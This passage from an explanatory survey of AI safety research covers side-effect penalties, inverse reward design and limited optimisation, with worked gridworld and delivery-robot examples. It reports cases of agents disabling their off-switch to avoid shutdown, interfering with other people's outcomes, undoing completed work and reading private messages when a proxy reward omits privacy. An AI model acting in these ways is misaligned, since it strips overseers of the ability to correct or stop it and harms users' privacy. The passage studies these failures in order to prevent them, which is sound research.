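where $s_J$ stands for the mentioned attributes and $s_K$ for the unmentioned ones. Proposition 2 states that if the unmentioned attributes really do stay fixed, the proxy equals true utility, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The proof is a single substitution. (The proxy still needs the right trade-offs among the attributes it does mention.)

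However, the gain may be zero. In the recommendation system that starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units in the budget. If they stay fixed, only 2 units remain for revenue and engagement, and these are already split in the best possible way. True utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

In Proposition 5, people recover this loss by regularly changing which attributes are frozen. In each round, the proxy includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. The system might first trade diversity for revenue, moving both to 5 and raising true utility to 18. It would then trade well-being for engagement in the same way and reach 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. But people have to compare every attribute's sensitivity to choose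 these two, so the process doesn't help with an attribute nobody has thought of.

It is also unclear how a robot could avoid changing something it hasn't been told about. A partial answer is that a robot's model of the world usually contains more than its reward does. The delivery robot has to represent fences to steer around them, so it can avoid changing them even if its reward has no term for property.

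### Penalising lost options

An impact penalty lowers the reward when the agent changes the world or closes off options, whichever kind of harm results. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalised reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some jobs require irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase can't.

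One possible measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Let $R(x; y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) The unreachability measure is $1 - R(s; s')$. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 to any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

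$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\{R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\; 0\}$$

This is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

Suppose a kitchen robot moves around a small grid and needs one of the three eggs on the counter for an omelette. The omelette is worth 40 points after movement costs, and each extra egg the robot knocks over saves it 2 points' worth of steps. A state records the robot's position and which eggs are whole. Breaking an egg permanently halves the number of reachable states, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which that egg is whole. The table compares the final state with the untouched kitchen, using a penalty strength of 20.

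| Eggs broken | Task reward | States still reachable | Total with unreachability | Total with relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 42 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 44 | 12.5% | 24 | 26.5 |

With unreachability, the robot breaks all three eggs because breaking the first egg already incurs the full penalty, whereas with relative reachability it breaks only the egg it needs. The penalty strength $\beta$ has to be between about 10.7 and 80. Below that range the robot breaks all three eggs, and above it the robot makes no omelette.

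Relative reachability has a milder version of the same weakness. It cannot exceed 1, so each further broken egg adds a smaller penalty. If there were six eggs on the counter, breaking all six would score 30.3, slightly more than breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a gridworld similar to the Sokoban task described earlier, where the shortest route traps a box in a corner and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Neither push can be exactly undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0, the score for the unsafe route, while those with relative reachability scored close to 1, the score for the safe route.

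### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total future reward the agent could earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

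$$R(s,a) - \beta\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything people want, and in the main experiments they were random. Turner and colleagues argue that serious damage affects many goals at once. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many kinds of widget harder to produce, probably including the kind its designers will ask for once they have corrected its reward. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

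In these experiments, the agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal square, which also ended the run. Ending the run reduces every $Q_i$ to zero, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the agent's net reward is $1 - \beta$. At the default $\beta$ of 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing, but if $\beta$ is above 1, it never finishes.

An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner in one gridworld and bumped into a person in another. Agents with 30 random auxiliary rewards avoided both side effects, and as few as five were enough to protect the crate. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later applied the method to SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Using just one random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with what they call "modest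 overhead".

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent facing shutdown can increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling its off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces arbitrary goals with tasks that people might set later. The agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to do those tasks. If a later task might be to carry a vase, the agent has a reason not to break it now. Designers have to choose a distribution of future tasks, and the paper suggests learning it from human feedback. That could make the extra reward more relevant, but it still wouldn't discourage a harm that affects none of the chosen tasks.

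### How the baseline can backfire

An impact penalty can cause new harms if designers choose the wrong baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses points when the customer eats the sushi, because the sushi is then gone for good, so the agent takes it off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is this interference, agents with no penalty scored 0.8, and agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0.

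A natural alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A robot that delivers medicine could have the same incentive to take the medicine away again.

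The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later. But it can miss delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step that the agent stays switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The agent can expect 250 points if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits until the next step to do so, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. Turner and colleagues fix this by having the agent simulate several steps of inaction after each choice, which requires a good model of the world.

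Several versions of the penalty were tested on five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with simulation | None |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
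| Attainable utility, baseline of never acting | Vase |
| Attainable utility, penalising only losses | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability, baseline of never acting | Off-switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same baseline and a penalty on gains.

The stepwise baseline still depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of following the road would be better, but someone who understands driving has to specify it.

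### What the tests leave open

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each gridworld. They kept the strength that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Their experiments show that a suitable strength exists in these gridworlds, but designers who don't know about a harm have no such measure to help them choose it.

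Turner and colleagues suggest a more practical approach: start with a high strength and lower it until the agent does its job. In the kitchen example, a designer who started at 100 and halved the strength would stop at 50. The robot would then break only the egg it needed, even with six on the counter. But the approach can fail if the harmful way of doing the job incurs little penalty.

General side-effect penalties seem unlikely to separate the delivery robot's use of private data from its use of harmless information. They would penalise breaking a fence, even if nobody had listed property damage, because it removes options. Reading a private message leaves every arrangement of streets, fences and parcels as reachable as before, so relative reachability over those arrangements gives no penalty. Attainable utility preservation might penalise reading the message, because knowing when people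 are home helps with many goals, but it would penalise reading a street map for the same reason. Adding the robot's memory to the state wouldn't separate the two either, since the robot can't easily forget the map or the message.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) avoided this difficulty by naming the harms. They penalised language-model agents using judge models that scored listed concerns such as honesty and fairness. In one of the MACHIAVELLI text games, the penalty reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent while the game reward stayed similar.

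### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses a different source of omissions. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and the agent later meets something that wasn't in any of them. The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one in the original situations only. By Bayes' rule,

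$$P(r \mid \tilde r, M) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r, M)\, P(r),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r$ is a candidate for the true one and $M$ stands for the situations the designers considered. A candidate is plausible if designers who held it could reasonably have written $\tilde r$ for those situations.

Suppose a robot crosses open country to reach a goal worth 20 points, losing 1 point for each square of path. Its designers never thought of lava, so the reward they wrote gives lava a value of zero. Because they tested the robot only on maps with paths and grass, they would have written the same reward whatever their opinion of lava. The robot now reaches a lava field, and it can either cross 3 squares of path and 2 of lava or go around on 8 squares of path. It considers three values for a square of lava equally likely.

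| Value of each lava square | Score for crossing | Score for going around |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 27 | 12 |
| 0 (as written) | 17 | 12 |
| −10 | −3 | 12 |
| Average | 13.7 | 12 |
| Worst case | −3 | 12 |

A robot that maximised the average reward would still cross the lava, so uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to keep it safe. It also has to plan cautiously, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case, which is the one around the lava.

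The robot must be able to tell lava from ordinary ground, and its candidate rewards must be able to assign different values to the two. If its camera detects only whether a square is passable, every candidate reward treats lava as path, and the robot crosses it. The designers don't have to tell the robot that lava is dangerous, but they do have to give it sensors and a world model that can represent lava as something new.

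Krakovna and colleagues point out that inverse reward design also assumes the written reward is correct for the situations the designers considered. It can therefore help only with harms that were absent from the tests. Suppose the robot could read customers' messages during its test deliveries, and the designers overlooked this. The robot would treat the missing penalty as evidence that people don't mind. If messages became available only after testing, it would treat them like lava and leave them alone.

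The state of the world can also provide evidence about what people want. A 2019 method by Rohin Shah and others assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an intact vase in a busy room suggests that someone has been careful with it. But Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with other people's changes, as in the sushi restaurant, because it takes the starting state as its standard.

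### Optimising less

Stronger optimisation can make a rare harmful plan common, as it did when the delivery robot chose the best of 5,000 random plans. Quantilisation, a form of limited optimisation, reduces this risk by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of always taking the best. Picking from the top 10 percent can make any kind of plan at most ten times as common, including kinds nobody has thought of. In the delivery example, one plan in 1,000 read private messages, so a robot that picked this way would read them only 1 percent of the time.

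Another version keeps the agent close to a trusted policy. Marklund and colleagues write it as a choice of a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim P}[\hat J(\pi)] - D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $\hat J$ is the expected proxy reward, $P_0$ is the trusted distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ grows as $P$ moves away from $P_0$. The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. The solution is

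$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat J(\pi)}.$$

Suppose the trusted policy takes the careful route in 97 percent of deliveries and each of the three harmful options in 1 percent. The proxy omits only privacy, so the careful route scores 6 and reading messages scores 8.

| Optimisation pressure $\lambda$ | Deliveries that read messages | Average proxy score | Average true utility |
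|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.93 | 5.85 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 5.99 | 5.87 |
| 1 | 7.1% | 6.14 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 36% | 6.72 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 81% | 7.61 | 1.16 |

A little pressure helps because it makes the crowd and fence routes rarer, but more does harm because it mostly makes reading messages more common. As in the recommendation example, the proxy score still rises, so the harm can't be detected from it.

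Marklund and colleagues, who also derived the bound on how much information a safe objective needs, prove a theorem about this middle ground that they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their trusted policies are the best random policies, which set the "contemporary value" described earlier. If there is some chance that these policies differ in true value, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount, combined with some positive $\lambda$, does better than the trusted policies.

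The proof constructs a proxy equal to a small multiple $\eta$ of the true reward plus independent random noise. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, average true value initially increases at the rate

$$\eta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi \sim P_0}(J(\pi))\big],$$

where $J$ is the true expected return. This rate is positive whenever the trusted policies can differ in value, because the noise is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one.

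The theorem proves that a suitable strength exists but gives no way to find it. It also applies only to a proxy constructed in the proof, which may differ from the one the designers have. Leaving a harm out of a proxy is usually unlike adding random noise, because the omission tends to favour policies that do the harm. For a given proxy in a known world, the initial rate of improvement is the covariance between proxy and true return under the trusted policy, which can be negative. If the trusted policy chose only between the careful route and reading messages, the privacy-blind proxy would lower true utility at every positive $\lambda$.

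### What each remedy costs in useful work

All these remedies give up some benefit, because they restrict the agent without knowing which of its options are harmful.

| Remedy | Useful work it can block | Unlisted harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Holding unmentioned attributes fixed | Gains that need resources from those attributes | None, if they really stay fixed |
| Impact penalty | Lasting changes that people want | Harm that leaves the agent's options much as they were |
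| Inverse reward design with cautious planning | Anything unfamiliar | Harm already possible in the tests |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | Methods the trusted policy rarely uses | Harm the trusted policy already does |

Suppose the city opens a footbridge that makes deliveries faster and harms nobody. Using it has a benefit of 9, compared with 6 for the careful route. An impact penalty would barely discourage the robot from using the bridge, since crossing it changes almost nothing, but it could stop the robot from installing a permanent parcel locker that a customer had asked for. A robot that uses inverse reward design and plans for the worst case would install the locker if its tests had included lockers, but it would avoid the bridge until someone told it the bridge was safe. If every route included something new, the robot might not set out at all.

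Staying close to a trusted policy limits useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour, and this drawback is harder to avoid. Suppose the trusted policy uses the footbridge once in 1,000 deliveries. The optimisation pressure has to reach about 2.3 before the robot crosses the bridge as often as it takes the careful route, and at that pressure it reads private messages about as often too. No single setting gives the designers most of the benefit of the bridge while keeping message-reading rare, because the proxy scores both simply as better ways to deliver parcels. The designers could add the bridge to the trusted policy by hand, but only after someone had checked that it was harmless.
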